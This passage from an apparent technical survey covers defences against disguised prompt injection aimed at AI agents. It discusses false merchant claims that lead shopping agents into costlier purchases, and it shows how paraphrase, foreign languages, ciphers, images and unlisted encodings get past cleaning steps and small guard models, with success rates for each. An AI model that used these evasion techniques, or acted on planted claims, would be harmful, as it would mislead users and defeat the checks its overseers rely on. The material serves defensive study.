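The study's third attack contains no instruction. The merchant makes a false factual claim, for instance about whether a cheaper product is still available, and the agent recommends a more expensive one. This worked in 73.3% of 90 scenarios on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The claim is in ordinary characters and plain language, so NFKC, invisible-character removal and decoding all leave it unchanged. Even a perfect detector of planted instructions would not flag it.

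How the text arrived also mattered. Google's consumer assistant rejected the strongest claim in all eight trials where the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed the same claim in all 12 trials where the assistant fetched it from a web page.

### What remains after cleaning

*SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, puts letter swaps, ASCII art and rewording in the same family of techniques. Only the letter swaps leave characters that a table can restore. Several other disguises also pass through all three cleaning steps:

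- A paraphrase avoids the words in a pattern rule. Adding more words to the rule catches some paraphrases and more innocent text.
- Another language makes English rules useless without hiding anything. The false claims in the AP2 study worked in 81.1% of trials across ten languages, with rates from 44.4% in Russian to 100% in German, Spanish and Japanese. The study's scanner did catch instructions in six languages besides English, but CASCADE's test texts were mostly English.
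- A private cipher comes with its own explanation in the prompt. Software would have to understand the explanation before it could decode the message, which calls for a language model.
- Text in an image contains no code points for NFKC to change. In *Blind, Not Weak*, guards that read only text blocked none of the requests in images until the pipeline transcribed them.
- An unlisted encoding is one that the model can read but the pipeline has no decoder for. Adding a decoder closes one gap, at the price of more false decodings.

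The last gap can grow without anyone changing the pipeline, because it depends on what the model can read.

### Whether stronger models widen the gap

Earlier results suggested that a short decoder list might be enough. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) concluded that models could decrypt text only if the encryption method occurred in their training data. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that a reasoning model did better on a less familiar substitution cipher, though most models scored near zero on complex ciphers.

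Newer models can read more kinds of disguised text. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several complex ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. A guard is usually much smaller than the agent it protects, so the agent can probably decode some text that the guard cannot. Giving the agent a code interpreter widens this gap, as *Reverse CAPTCHA* showed with invisible text.

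However, a model that can read a disguise may also notice it. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), four recent models analysed 100 attacks on websites, each in a disguised and an undisguised version. All four detected the disguise 98.9% of the time, but they fully identified the technique only 49 to 59% of the time. The disguise did not significantly change how severe they rated the attacks. Among the much smaller models Maddula tested, Gemma 2 9B gave safe responses to 83% of the Base64 requests, while Mistral 7B misunderstood 97% of them.

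But those four models were examining attack strings, which is different from noticing one while booking a flight. The AP2 study shows that recognition during a task can be unreliable. A premium version of Google's assistant once identified the merchant's claim as a test of its resistance to prompt injection, yet it followed the claim in 11 of the other 12 trials on the same page. Greater capability didn't consistently help. The false claim worked 67.1% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.3% on the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It worked in only 1.2% of scenarios on Claude Opus 5, partly because that model often asked the merchant to confirm availability, so training can make a large difference.

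On this evidence, stronger models can read more encodings that a fixed decoder list or a small guard misses. They may also resist disguised instructions better, but a developer can't infer this from a model's general ability. Whenever the agent's model changes, the developer should test which harmless encoded sentences the new model can read and compare the result with the decoder list. A judge model as capable as the agent's model would more easily keep up with what the agent can read, but it would cost more per text.

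### Reading the page as a picture

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts a picture of text into characters. A program that renders a web page and applies OCR to the picture gets roughly what a person would see. Split words come out whole, as in Microsoft's email service, and a Cyrillic "і" in "fundіng" will probably come out as a Latin "i".

A check that reads only a picture of the text misses sentences written in tag characters. Giving the model only the OCR text would keep those sentences out, but the model would lose link addresses and exact file contents, and it would receive every recognition error.

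Transcription is hard to avoid when text is already in an image. In *Blind, Not Weak*, it raised the share of harmful images that text-only guards blocked from zero to between 67% and 90%. It also made the guards block more harmless requests, but the size of this increase varied greatly. Llama Guard 3 blocked 70 percentage points more attacks and 9 points more harmless requests, while for WildGuard the increases were 84 and 69 points. Developers should therefore measure false alarms with the guard their agent will use. The study tested requests drawn as images, so results may differ for rendered web pages.

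### Asking a model to restate the text

A language model can restate a paraphrase, a foreign sentence or an unlisted cipher in plain English without a separate decoder for each, so restatement is the only method here that directly addresses private ciphers. It also loses information. Zhang and colleagues found that transcripts of images preserved 79.6% of the important words in the original request, compared with 39.6% for restatements. WildGuard blocked 92% of the harmful images when it was given the raw transcript and about 69% when it was given the restatement.

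Restatement also reduced wrongful blocking, from 69% to about 48% of the harmless images, so it may be more useful for avoiding false alarms than for catching attacks. With transcription and restatement, the pipeline took 1.9 times as long as a guard alone.

The restating model also has to read hostile text, and it may follow an instruction it was only supposed to describe. The study's prompt instructs the model not to solve or comply with the request. Giving this model no tools is safer still, because a mistake can then affect only the text it returns.

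### Classifiers on the model's internal activations

Another approach leaves the text unchanged and examines the activations, the numbers that the agent's model computes while reading it. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained a classifier on these activations to detect requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. The classifier has 262,000 parameters on Llama 3.1 8B and adds very little computation.

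The researchers tested the classifier on five character-level ciphers and measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier reached 99.90% on plain text but only about 60% on the ciphers, which the model couldn't read. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers, the classifier reached up to 98.85% without being retrained.

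Unlike a decoder list, the check therefore improved as the model got better at interpreting the text. When the classifier failed, the model also failed to interpret the text. The check wouldn't cover an agent that passes an encoded string straight to a tool, because the model might never process the decoded version.

The result has not yet been shown to hold for agents. He and his colleagues tested neither prompt injection nor attackers who optimise against the classifier. A planted instruction such as "forward this file" has no dangerous topic for a weapons-request classifier to detect. Long technical conversations still caused false alarms. The method also needs access to the model's activations, which developers don't have when they use a commercial model through an ordinary interface.

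### Limiting what the agent may do

The remaining approach is to limit the damage from the disguised text that will still get through. Zhao and colleagues do this for shell commands by asking the user before running a heavily disguised one. The AP2 study applies the idea to payments, with checks that don't depend on how the merchant words a description.

The agent now looks up payment details with a single-use token instead of an email address. The token is tied to the user's session, the cart and the merchant, so a planted instruction can't redirect the lookup to somebody else's account. The program also records each product and price when the merchant displays them, and later rejects a cart with an extra item, a changed price, a different payee or a wrong total. In the study, the cart checks stopped all seven kinds of altered cart and rejected no legitimate ones.

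They also accepted all 68 carts that resulted from false claims, because each contained a real product at its displayed price. For these cases, the study adds a rule that the agent must ask the user before buying something more expensive than the cheapest match if the user set no budget. The rule flagged all 68 purchases to the user. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product where the user had stated no budget, but none of the 8 where the user had stated one.

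Confirmation protects only users who read the question before they click. The rule also does nothing when the merchant promotes the cheapest product.
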